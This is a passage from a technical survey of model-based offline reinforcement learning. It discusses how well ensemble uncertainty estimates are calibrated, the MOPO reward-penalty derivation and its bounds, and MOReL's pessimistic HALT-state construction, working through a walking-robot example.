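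In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the released model on ten 20-second episodes. Ensemble spread ranked the model's errors very well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts. Spread and error both grow during a rollout, which alone could produce such a correlation, but spread also ranked errors better than step count did.

The spread was far too small. If it were an accurate standard deviation of normally distributed errors, 68% of the errors would fall within it. Singh found that only 16% did after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger over 100 steps and 42 times larger over 368. Because this factor grows along the rollout, the coefficient λ cannot correct for it.

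Singh traced the shortfall to several causes. The five members are small output layers on top of one shared network, so each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Training separate networks brought the spread closer to the error by a factor of 1.8, although those networks also had more parameters in total. The released program also feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to all members after every step, so errors from earlier steps never appear as disagreement. When each member instead continued from its own predictions, the share of errors within one spread rose from 4.6% to 33% over 100 steps.

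A third problem is the loss, which penalises the squared distance between the truth and a value sampled from each predicted distribution. On average this loss equals (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is 0, so training drives the predicted variance towards zero regardless of the real noise. At one step the error was 1,827 times the predicted standard deviation. The released program does not use the predicted standard deviation in its penalty, but a MOPO-style penalty on this model would be close to zero.

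A reward penalty applied at every step has to cover only that step's error, so the one-step shortfall matters more than the growing gap. Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect on a controller remains unknown.

### Biased Dreams: falling uncertainty in image models

When a controller works from camera images instead of measured states such as joint angles, a latent dynamics model can compress recent images into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state. The model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The best-known design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) used in the Dreamer family. Several methods estimate the RSSM's uncertainty with an ensemble, as they would for measured states.

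Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, examined how closely ensemble spread follows the models' real errors. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. The models compressed 64 × 64 pixel images into a latent state with a random part of 30 numbers and a deterministic part of 200. A second version replaced the random part with 32 variables of 32 categories each. For each task, they trained five agents online for a million environment steps. They then trained five separate networks to predict the next latent state and measured uncertainty as the difference between the five predicted distributions.

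Berger and colleagues compared two kinds of 50-step rollout. In one, a real image corrected the latent state before each prediction. In the other, the model continued from its own predictions with no further images, as it does when Dreamer trains a policy. For each agent, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest uncertainty and the ten with the highest, and ran ten rollouts from each. An additional network translated latent states into body positions. Running the same actions in the simulator gave the true positions for comparison.

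In the rollouts without images, the error in body position kept growing from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. But the uncertainty stayed low and flat from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly fell to the same low level.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards familiar regions of the latent space. For example, a rollout that starts with a stumble might turn into ordinary running within a few steps, even though the real robot would have fallen. The five networks were trained on a lot of ordinary running, so their predictions of what comes next agree. This agreement may be justified at each step, but it does not show whether the real robot could have reached those states.

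The pull toward familiar states also inflated predicted rewards. Berger and colleagues ran rollouts from 1,000 random starts per agent and compared the predicted rewards with those from the same actions in the simulator. The predictions were accurate with image corrections but systematically too high without them. The agents had learned to perform well, so the familiar states mostly had high rewards. Penalizing ensemble spread would give little protection here, because the spread shrinks as the rollout drifts into these states.

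By contrast, when an ensemble predicted the measured physical state of HalfCheetah, its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, and the error and spread grew together, as a penalty requires. Frauenknecht and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Biased Dreams*, likewise show that spread and model error are high in the same regions for measured states, provided the networks have enough capacity to fit the dynamics.

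This contrast is tentative. The evidence for the pull comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, and the paper describes it as an observation, not a definitive finding. The physical-state model also came from a different method and was tested on one body. Finally, the agents learned online, but in a log of poor walking the familiar states would earn little reward, so the pull might not inflate rewards in the same way.

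### Other image models, and a changed system

The pull towards familiar states does not appear in every image model. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block, using three predictors on top of a fixed, pretrained image network. The predictors' disagreement kept growing over 50 steps instead of falling, but it still became worse at ranking the errors. Its correlation with them fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. Vakalis tested five predictors of a similar kind on the cheetah and found a correlation of 0.678 when the actions came from a trained policy, but almost no correlation (0.027) when the actions were random and the behavior unfamiliar.

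Khan and Šiljak also changed the physics after training. On a slippery floor, the prediction error rose to 2.79 times its usual value, while the disagreement fell to 0.77 times. A change of lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised the disagreement to 1.13 times. The training data contained only one level of friction, so training did not require the predictors to detect differences in friction. All three ignored how the block had moved in the preceding frames, so none could detect the slippery floor, and more varied starting weights would not change that.

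These three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, but the published model did not account for the block's motion either. Khan and Šiljak make no claim about ensembles on measured states, but the reasoning seems to apply there too. If a knee joint wears out after the log ends, five models trained on that log can still agree closely on how the knee behaved before it wore out.

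### Calibrating the spread

Calibration rescales the spread so that its size matches real errors. Most recent work uses conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors. The usual version, as *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) sets it out for learned dynamics, works on held-out data. Applied to an ensemble's spread, it has three steps:

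1. Keep n transitions out of training. For each, divide the size of the prediction error by the spread.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Sort the ratios and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new state and action, predict the range from μ* − q × spread to μ* + q × spread.

With 99 held-out transitions and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest ratio. The range then contains the true value with at least 90% probability, however poor the ensemble is, provided the new transition is exchangeable with the held-out ones. This means they must all come from the same source, so that shuffling them together would change nothing.

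A policy that departs from the log breaks this condition. Suppose q is 7 for the walking robot. An ordinary stride, with a spread of 0.014, gets a reasonable range of 1.00 ± 0.10. The step after the lunge gets 3.0 ± 0.44, which misses the true speed of 0. The guarantee doesn't cover the lunge, so this miss doesn't violate it.

Time steps within a rollout are not exchangeable either, since each depends on the one before. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore calibrates on whole trajectories. It uses conformal prediction to set the uncertainty threshold above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. The guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions by mistake, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead calibrates how far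 the real dynamics may lie from the model's prediction, so that a controller can prepare for the worst case within that distance. This method also assumes exchangeable data.

Singh multiplied the ensemble spread of the ANYmal model by a different factor for each rollout length. When fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, these multipliers brought the share of errors within one spread close to 68% at every length. Large errors were still too common. Over 100 steps, 84% of errors fell within two spreads, compared with 95% for a bell curve. On models that Singh trained, with whole episodes held out, the multipliers worked in only 72 of 180 checks, although the average across all checks was close to the target.

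A single multiplier for all states cannot correct a spread that is accurate in one place and far too small in another. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses camera images to adjust the correction to the robot's surroundings, including places without collected data. This can help only if the images show whatever causes the model's errors. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) replaces ensemble spread with a separate network that predicts the size and direction of the model's errors, then scales the result conformally. It also keeps the planner inside a region that contains most of the calibration data. Its calibration relies on representative rollouts from varied starts and goals, which a strictly offline learner may be unable to collect.

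In offline RL, *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses an ensemble that predicts long-run value instead of the next state. It divides the ensemble's disagreement by one conformal constant to make the numbers comparable between tasks, though Upadhyay acknowledges that this gives no guarantee for individual states. In a single training run, leaving out this step cut the score on Hopper medium-replay from 59.3 to 16.1. In the paper's main results, the full method averaged 101.6 on the same task over three runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

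*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) notes that disagreement between models can stay small while their predictions are wrong, and bases uncertainty on observed errors instead. Its safety filter compares each prediction with what then happens and widens or narrows its uncertainty range to match the error. This could catch the worn knee or the slippery floor once the system is running, but it cannot help while the policy is still training on logged data.

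### Alternatives to the plain spread

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests replacing an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less compute. This method runs one network ten times with random parts switched off and measures disagreement as the variance of the results. The ten passes use the same trained weights, so an error in those weights can affect all of them.

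Infoprop, which Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, treats the members' predictions as noisy measurements of one true outcome. It merges them into a single estimate that gives more weight to members with a smaller predicted variance, and adds up the estimated loss of information along the rollout. Ordinary rollouts, which pick a random member at each step, exaggerate the system's randomness as disagreement accumulates. In a one-dimensional test, Infoprop stayed much closer to the true range of outcomes. The merging assumes that the members are unbiased wherever the method relies on the model, so that their errors tend to cancel, but errors that the members share do not cancel.

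*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses the models' value predictions instead of a spread penalty. For each state and action, the method computes the long-run value that each model predicts, keeps the models with the lowest values and averages those values, giving the most weight to the lowest. Disagreement then matters only when it affects future reward, and there is no penalty to scale against the reward. The proof that the resulting estimate is cautious requires the true dynamics to be among the sampled models. The lunge example does not meet this condition, since even the most pessimistic of the five models predicts a speed of 2.9.

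## Why does subtracting uncertainty from the reward protect against model error?

A policy that exploits the model gets its high return from wrong predictions. If the training program lowers each simulated reward by at least as much as the model's error at that step can inflate the return, no policy's penalised return in the model can exceed its return on the real system. The policy with the highest penalised return will therefore do at least that well on the real system. Yu and colleagues prove this for MOPO. Their proof requires a penalty that is never too small, which ensemble spread does not ensure. The proof is therefore a good reason to use a penalty, but its guarantee does not apply to the programs that people run.

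### A choice between two actions

Suppose the walking robot can choose between two actions. Action A is an ordinary stride, with a predicted reward r of 1.0 and an uncertainty u of 0.014. Action B is the push-off from a deep crouch, for which the models now predict a reward of 1.5, with u = 0.74. The penalised reward is r − λu.

| λ | A: stride | B: crouch | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
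| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.13 | B |
| 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 | equal |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.76 | A |
| 5 | 0.93 | −2.20 | A |

The choice switches from B (the crouch) to A (the stride) at λ = (1.5 − 1.0)/(0.74 − 0.014), or about 0.69. For the policy to choose the more uncertain action, each extra unit of uncertainty has to bring at least λ units of extra predicted reward. Above 0.69, the policy picks the stride whether or not the crouch is really better. This loses half a unit of reward if the crouch would have earned 1.5, but gains a full unit if the crouch would have earned 0.

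Over a longer walk, later rewards can outweigh the penalty. With λ = 1, one push-off scores 0.23 less than a stride. If it brings the robot into a familiar gait with a speed of 1.1 instead of 1.0, the gain on all later steps is worth 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, so the policy takes the risk. Yu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage over MOReL, which ends the rollout at a threshold, because the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. But one bad push-off could also make the robot fall and lose every later reward, and a safe value of λ has to account for that.

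### From one wrong prediction to a wrong return

As before, J(π) is a policy's return on the real system, Ĵ(π) is its return in the model, and V(s) is its value on the real system from state s onwards. For one state and action, define

G(s, a) = (average of V(s′) when the model T̂ picks s′) − (average of V(s′) when the real dynamics T pick s′)

G is the amount by which a single wrong prediction overrates the future. It is zero if the model is right, and also if the model is wrong in a way that makes no difference to later reward. The telescoping lemma connects these single errors to the whole return:

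Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Ê[ G(s₀, a₀) + γ G(s₁, a₁) + γ² G(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here Ê is the average over rollouts of the policy in the model.

The proof compares a series of walks that mix model and real transitions. Let Wⱼ be the expected return when the model supplies the first j transitions and the real system supplies the rest. Then W₀ is the real return J(π), and Wⱼ approaches the model's return Ĵ(π) as j grows. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + …, so it equals Ĵ(π) − J(π). The walks behind Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ are the same up to state sⱼ and action aⱼ. The next state comes from the real system in Wⱼ and from the model in Wⱼ₊₁, and both walks continue on the real system after that. So Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ = γʲ⁺¹ Ê[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)], and summing over j gives the lemma.

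The full-torque lunge, with a return of 300 in the model and 3 on the real system, is a good test of the lemma. At every step of the simulated run, the model predicts that the robot will still be upright. An upright robot's true value under this policy is 3, the reward for one more lunge. The true next state is a robot on the ground, which has a value of 0. So G = 3 at every step, and the lemma gives a gap of 0.99 × 3 × 100 = 297, exactly the difference between the two returns. Each error is modest, but the gap is large because the model repeats the error at every step of a run that would really have ended after one lunge.

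Moving terms around gives

J(π) = Ê[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − γ G(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

If someone knew G and subtracted γG from each reward, even a bad model would give the policy's true return. The lunge's reward would be 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 per step, which adds up to 3.

Yu and colleagues adapted the lemma from *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018), which was about online learning. One of that paper's bounds averages the model's error over the states that the policy visits on the real system, so evaluating it exactly for each new policy would require new real trials. Luo and colleagues avoided this by keeping each new policy close to one that had already collected data. MOPO's version averages over states visited in the model, where rollouts require only computing time. However, G then contains the policy's value on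 the real system, which an offline learner does not know.

### Replacing the unknown value by a distance

The next steps remove G from the formula by making the estimate more cautious. The first replaces G with its absolute value, |G|. This makes the estimate somewhat less accurate, because the formula now penalizes the policy for the model's pessimistic errors as well as its optimistic ones.

Bounding |G| does not require knowing V exactly, only that V is c times some function in a chosen set F. For any two distributions, take the difference between a function's average under one and its average under the other. The largest such difference over all functions in F is a distance between the distributions, called an integral probability metric. |G(s, a)| is at most c times the distance d between T̂(s, a) and T(s, a). The bound uses the largest difference because V could be c times any function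 in F.

The distance d is still unknown, because the true dynamics are. Yu and colleagues therefore assume an admissible error estimator, a function u with

d(T̂(s, a), T(s, a)) ≤ u(s, a) for every state s and action a

The whole derivation then takes four lines, with λ = γc:

- J(π) = Ê[ Σ γᵗ (r − γG) ]
- ≥ Ê[ Σ γᵗ (r − γ|G|) ]
- ≥ Ê[ Σ γᵗ (r − γc·d(T̂, T)) ]
- ≥ Ê[ Σ γᵗ (r − λu) ]

The last line, denoted J̃(π), is the policy's return in a changed decision problem with the model's dynamics and the penalised reward r − λu. Everything in it can be computed offline, and any RL algorithm can maximise it. If u is admissible, J̃(π) is a lower bound on the real return, so a policy with a penalised return of 60 in the model has a return of at least 60 on the real system. The derivation assumes that the reward function is known. If the model has to predict the reward too, u must also cover the error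 in that prediction.

### What MOPO's theorem guarantees

A floor alone isn't worth much, since a floor of minus a million would also be correct. Theorem 4.4 in MOPO limits how much the caution can cost. Let ε(π) be the discounted sum of u along the policy's rollouts in the model, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π

The proof has three steps. First, the real return of π̂ is at least its penalised return. Second, no other policy π has a higher penalised return than π̂. Third, the penalised return of π is at most 2λε(π) below its real return, because the model may underestimate that return by up to λε(π) and the penalty subtracts another λε(π).

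Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee. If π̂ is the policy with the highest return in the model, then J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − λε(π) − λε(π̂). The last term is the uncertainty along π̂'s own path, and training without a penalty does nothing to keep it small. In the lunge example it is very large. The penalty removes this term from the bound, so the guarantee depends only on the uncertainty along the path of the comparison policy π. If the log covers the careful stepping policy well, then π̂ must do almost as well as careful stepping, no matter how many errors elsewhere in the model make other policies look better.

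Since the theorem holds for every π, the best comparison counts. Take rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and λ = 99. Suppose there are three possible gaits:

| Policy | Real return | Average u per step | 2λε | Guaranteed for π̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 50 | 0.0002 | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Faster gait | 80 | 0.001 | 19.8 | 60.2 |
| Sprint | 95 | 0.003 | 59.4 | 35.6 |

The learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy, up to an allowance of 4. Yu and colleagues expect this allowance to be small because the model was trained on the behaviour policy's data. That is plausible but not certain, because ε is measured along rollouts in the model, and a long rollout can drift away from the logged data even when the behaviour policy chooses the actions.

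The faster gait gives a better guarantee, 60.2, which is more than the behaviour policy earns. The theorem therefore allows the learned policy to improve on the logged behaviour, provided that a better policy exists where u is small. The sprint is the best of the three gaits, but the model's predictions for it are too uncertain for it to help. Maximising the penalised return automatically trades return against uncertainty, so nobody has to decide in advance how much uncertainty to accept. If the model were perfect and u were zero everywhere, π̂ would be the best possible policy.

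The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest penalised return. It is about expected return, so it does not limit how often the robot falls.

### How large the theoretical λ is

The most general choice of distance is total variation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so c = 1/(1 − γ) and

λ = γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, while with γ = 0.9 it is only 9. At λ = 99, a model error of 0.01, meaning the model misplaces one percent of the probability, lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the whole reward of the best possible step. The coefficient is so large because a single wrong transition might make the robot lose all later reward. Yu and colleagues give the same formula for rewards between −1 and 1, but values then cover a range twice as wide, so with the usual definition of total variation λ should be 198 rather than 99.

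The penalty can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it stays on its feet. In the model it never falls, while on the real system it falls with a probability of 1% at each step and stays down. Its return is 100 in the model and 50.25 in reality. The total variation error is exactly 0.01, so a perfect estimator would give u = 0.01, and the penalised return would be 100 × (1 − 0.99) = 1, which is a correct lower bound but far below the real return.

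Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the largest gap that a given model error can cause. For an error of 0.01 at every step and γ = 0.99, the classical bound is 99 and theirs is about 49.7. They construct a pair of decision problems like the one above to prove that no smaller bound is possible. The classical bound is too high because it counts a new one percent of error at every step, even though a robot that has fallen cannot fall again. MOPO's derivation introduces the same excess when it replaces the upright robot's real value, 50.25, with the worst possible value, 100.

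But even the tight bound allows a one percent error to halve the return, so tightening the bound solves only part of the problem. The rest of the problem is that small errors can actually cause large losses over long horizons.

A conference reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper made a similar point, calling the bound "very loose in general" and noting that λ is far larger than the largest reward. The reviewer attributed this to taking the maximum over all possible value functions and suggested studying how model errors affect the actual values instead.

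### The Wasserstein alternative

Total variation also ignores how far off a prediction is. If the true next speed is 1.000 and the model predicts 1.001 with certainty, the two distributions don't overlap and their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 50. The D4RL locomotion simulators are deterministic, so the distance there is 1 for every Gaussian prediction and for every point prediction that isn't exactly right. An admissible u would have to be 1 almost everywhere, so the penalty would be about the same for every action and could not steer the policy.

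The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far a prediction is from the truth. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When the model and the true dynamics are both deterministic, it is the distance between the predicted and true next states, here 0.001. Lu and colleagues use this to justify comparing ensemble spread with prediction error on the benchmarks.

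In return, the value function has to be smooth. There must be a constant L such that

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for all pairs of states and for every policy. The coefficient is then λ = γL. If a small change of state never changes the value much, L is small and the penalty is mild.

Legged robots do not fit this assumption well. Suppose the robot recovers from a lean of 20 degrees but falls at 20.1. Under the careful policy the two postures are worth about 100 and 0, so L is at least about 1,000 per degree, and a model error of a tenth of a degree would need a penalty of about 99. Luo and colleagues call the assumption strong even for the value function of a learned model, and point out that not every real environment has the property. Their method could push the learned model towards smooth values during training, but MOPO needs smoothness on the real system, which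 nobody can change or, in general, check from a log. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer total variation in their theory unless an engineer has prior knowledge of the system. But their program penalises a predicted standard deviation in units of the state, which is closer in form to the Wasserstein version.

A very large λ can also do harm. If λ = 99 and an ordinary stride has u = 0.014, each stride earns a penalised reward of 1 − 1.39 = −0.39. If a fall ends the episode with no further reward, a policy that falls immediately then scores better than one that walks. The lower bound on the real return still holds, but the policy that maximises it is useless.

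### When u does not bound the error

The argument above depends on u being at least as large as the true error for every state and action. Ensemble spread does not guarantee this. For the lunge, the members' standard deviation is 0.063 while their error is 3. With λ = 1, the penalised return is about 294, almost a hundred times the real return of 3, so it is not a lower bound.

A larger λ can make up for an uncertainty estimate that is too small. In this example, the ordinary stride overtakes the lunge once λ reaches about 41. But that λ also lowers the stride's reward to 0.43 and the crouch's to about −29. Calculating the 41 also requires knowing the lunge's real outcome, which the log can't provide because it contains no lunge.

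Valid error bounds exist for small problems. If the log contains a state and action n times, and the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1, its average over those n tries is within √(ln(2/ξ)/2n) of the truth with probability at least 1 − ξ. At 95% confidence, that is 0.14 for a hundred tries and 0.014 for ten thousand. Jin, Yang and Wang build their theory on bounds of this type in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). They require the penalty to be at least as large as the error everywhere, with a stated probability, and they subtract it where online methods would add a bonus for exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is then small where data are plentiful, and that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

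A robot with 17 continuous measurements almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits does not work. A neural network has to generalise between similar states, and nobody knows how to bound the error of that generalisation. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly addresses this by dividing the states and actions into two regions. In the region it classifies as unsafe, it uses the largest possible value as the penalty, which is always valid. In the other region, it uses a multiple of u and has to assume that this bounds the error. A mistake shared by all the ensemble members in the region classified as safe would still go undetected.

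Yu and colleagues write that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave the design of confidence intervals with strong guarantees outside the scope of the paper. Because u isn't a true bound, they let the user choose λ instead of using its theoretical value, with a larger λ if u underestimates the error and a smaller one if u overestimates it.

For most D4RL tasks they tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 and kept the one with the better final performance. The values they used range from 0.5 to 5. When Lu and colleagues searched more widely, over several estimators, the best values ranged from 0.21 on one Walker2d dataset to 39 on one Hopper dataset. These values are not directly comparable with 99, because here λ multiplies a spread in the units of the model's outputs instead of a probability. Still, they show that no single value suits every task, partly because the scale of ensemble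 spread depends on the task, as Upadhyay notes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such penalties still need careful tuning. Choosing λ by final performance also requires running policies on the real system, or on a simulator standing in for it, which strictly offline control does not allow.

In one experiment on two tasks, MOPO (Yu et al.) comes close to testing the theory directly by replacing the estimate u with the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator.

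| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Cheetah jump |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO's estimate | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 |

Penalizing the true error instead of the estimate performed about 9% better on the first task and 5% worse on the second. Yu and colleagues conclude that their estimate is accurate enough. The result also suggests that a perfect u would not have improved performance much on these tasks. It is weak evidence for other settings because both tasks use the same simulated body, and the true error was not available from the simulator for the other two tasks in the comparison.

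The conference reviewers of MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, disagreed about how much the gap between its theory and its implementation matters. One described a "vast chasm" between the theory and the method, and complained that without the theory MOPO is just another penalty that happened to work. Another suspected that the good results came from something other than the theoretical argument, or that the benchmarks were a poor test of offline RL. The meta-review called the gap the most important limitation but still recommended acceptance because of the new analysis and the strong experiments.

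The derivation shows what a penalty has to do and why it should grow with the model's error. But it doesn't give engineers a number they can rely on for a particular robot, and Lin and colleagues point out that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policy worse.

### Why this is not reward shaping

Changing the reward to influence training is an old idea in RL. Its best-known form, potential-based reward shaping, has the opposite purpose to MOPO's penalty. An engineer who wants a robot to learn faster may add hints to the reward, for instance a bonus for getting closer to a goal. The danger is that the robot learns to collect hints instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. Assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

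γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The best policy stays the best, whatever the dynamics are.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the discounted shaping rewards along an infinite trajectory form another telescoping sum, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. This term doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the potential has to be bounded and, in tasks that end, should normally be zero in the final state.

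A potential therefore cannot keep the robot out of the deep crouch. Suppose an engineer sets Φ = −0.74 for the crouch and 0 for all other states. Entering the crouch lowers the reward by 0.99 × 0.74 = 0.73. Leaving it one step later adds 0.74, which discounting reduces to 0.73, so the two cancel exactly. MOPO's penalty depends on the action as well as the state and is never positive, so later steps cannot cancel it, and a policy that keeps choosing uncertain actions keeps losing reward.

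Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any change that is not potential-based may make a worse policy the best one, unless more is known about the decision problem. Ordinary shaping tries to avoid this, but MOPO changes the best policy on purpose. In the learned model, where training takes place, the best policy is the lunge, with a return of 300 against 100 for careful steps. Potential-based shaping would keep the lunge as the best policy. The penalty has to make careful steps the best policy in the model, because they are the better policy on the real system.

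The same property makes the penalty risky when u overestimates the model's error. Where the model is accurate but the ensemble members disagree, the penalty can replace a better policy with a worse one, as it would for a crouch that truly earned 1.5. Bahrpeyma advises keeping to the potential-based form in offline RL where possible, and reporting performance under the original reward. MOPO cannot use the potential-based form, but the advice on reporting applies fully, since a high penalised return may mean only that the policy stays where the ensemble agrees.

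## What changes if the model is cut off where it is uncertain?

A reward penalty lowers the policy's reward in an uncertain region but still lets the policy enter. MOReL, published in the same year as MOPO, ends the simulated rollout there and treats every later step as earning a low reward. This gives a similar guarantee, and in practice the uncertainty estimate can be less precise because it only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. However, the policy can't use any route that passes through an uncertain region, even briefly. A third option is to end the rollout without a penalty. This keeps bad predictions out of the training data, but offline it can leave the policy optimizing value estimates whose errors are never corrected.

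### The detector and the HALT state

MOReL classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. In the theory, a pair is known only if the data guarantees that the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the true dynamics is at most α. The model may therefore be accurate for a pair classified as unknown.

Kidambi and colleagues then build a pessimistic MDP from the model. Known pairs keep the model's dynamics and their normal reward. An unknown pair always leads to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of −κ at every step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, reaching HALT is worth −100. Any RL algorithm or planner can look for the best policy in this MDP.

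In practice, a state-action pair is unknown if the largest difference between any two of the four networks' mean predictions exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the program computes this difference for every logged pair and takes the mean plus β standard deviations. Kidambi and colleagues tune β for each dataset, but never let the threshold exceed the largest difference in the log. A simulated rollout that exceeds the threshold ends immediately with one large penalty, instead of staying in HALT forever. On Hopper, the penalty is the lowest reward in the log minus 50.

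### A bound from both sides

Let Jₚ(π) be a policy's return in the pessimistic MDP and J(π) its return on the real system. Rewards lie between −R and R, and κ = R. D₀ is the total variation distance between the true starting states and those estimated from the log. T is the step at which the policy first takes an unknown pair on the real system, and is infinite if it never does. Kidambi and colleagues prove that

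Jₚ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2R·D₀/(1 − γ) + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

Jₚ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2R·D₀/(1 − γ) − 2γRα/(1 − γ)² − 2R·E[γᵀ]/(1 − γ)

The pessimistic return can exceed the real one only because of errors in the starting states or in the known region. It can fall short because of those same errors or because the policy enters the unknown region.

The proof uses an intermediate problem that keeps the true dynamics for known pairs and sends unknown pairs to HALT. Its trajectories match the real ones up to step T. After that, HALT gives a reward of −R per step and the real system gives at most R, so the two returns differ by at most γᵀ · 2R/(1 − γ). The intermediate return is never higher than the real one, because HALT gives the lowest possible reward. Replacing the true dynamics with the model for known pairs adds the α term, because the model's trajectory diverges from the intermediate one with probability at most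 α at each step.

The last term shrinks quickly if the policy stays in known territory for long. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99:

| First unknown pair | γᵀ | Largest loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| At the first step (T = 0) | 1 | 200 |
| After 100 steps | 0.37 | 73 |
| After 500 steps | 0.0066 | 1.3 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The final guarantee depends on T only for the comparison policy. As with MOPO, the learned policy does at least as well as any other policy π, minus π's own loss from unknown pairs, any shortfall in planning, and twice the error terms. But MOPO measures uncertainty along model rollouts, which may drift, whereas T is defined on the real system.

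The α term is as loose as its counterparts in MOPO. With α = 0.01, it allows a loss of 396 in the final guarantee, about twice the range of possible returns. Total variation is also as poor a fit for the deterministic benchmarks here as in MOPO's theory, since a detector that applied it literally would classify every state-action pair as unknown. The ensemble rule avoids this problem but provides no guarantee, because the networks can all make the same mistake.

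### Improving on the behaviour policy

The behaviour policy is the most useful comparison, because the log covers what it does. With enough data, every pair it takes appears often enough to count as known, so its T is infinite and the last term disappears. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's return falls below the behaviour policy's by at most the planning shortfall plus a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of logged walks.

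The data requirement is severe. The walks must be independent, and there must be at least

n ≥ C/d² × log(1/(δd))

of them. Here d is the discounted share of time that the behaviour policy spends on its rarest pair, δ sets the allowed probability of failure, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves open. If the rarest pair takes up a thousandth of the time and δ = 0.05, n is about ten million times C. The sampling error also grows when some starting states or transitions are rare. For a robot, whose states almost never repeat exactly, d has no useful value. The result explains why the method should improve on old controllers when data are plentiful, but an engineer cannot use it to decide whether a particular log is large enough.

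### What no offline method can recover

If the best policy needs actions that the log lacks, MOReL may not find it. Suppose the best policy spends a discounted share ε of its time on missing pairs. With unlimited data and perfect planning, MOReL loses at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)² compared with that policy. Kidambi and colleagues show that no offline method can do much better in the worst case, because for small ε there are problems in which every method loses at least

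Rε / (4(1 − γ)² log(1/(1 − γ)))

The example is a row of states in which only one action in the last state earns a reward. Each earlier state offers three actions, and one of them leads forward. The log shows the step from the first state to the second, a step back, and the rewarded action at the end, but not how to go forward from the second state. The untried actions look alike, so a learned policy has to guess at every state, and wrong guesses set it back. With γ = 0.99, it needs at least 10,000 steps on average to reach the end, and discounting over that many steps reduces the reward to almost nothing.

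The two bounds depend on ε in the same way and, apart from the logarithm, on γ as well, but their values can be far apart. For R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.002, MOReL may lose up to 40, while the unavoidable loss is about 1.1. A better algorithm could perhaps narrow that gap, but it could not learn about the untried actions. In experiments with datasets of equal size, MOReL's two-legged walker reached a return of 3,709 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,290 with data from an untrained one.

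### Hard cut-off or soft penalty

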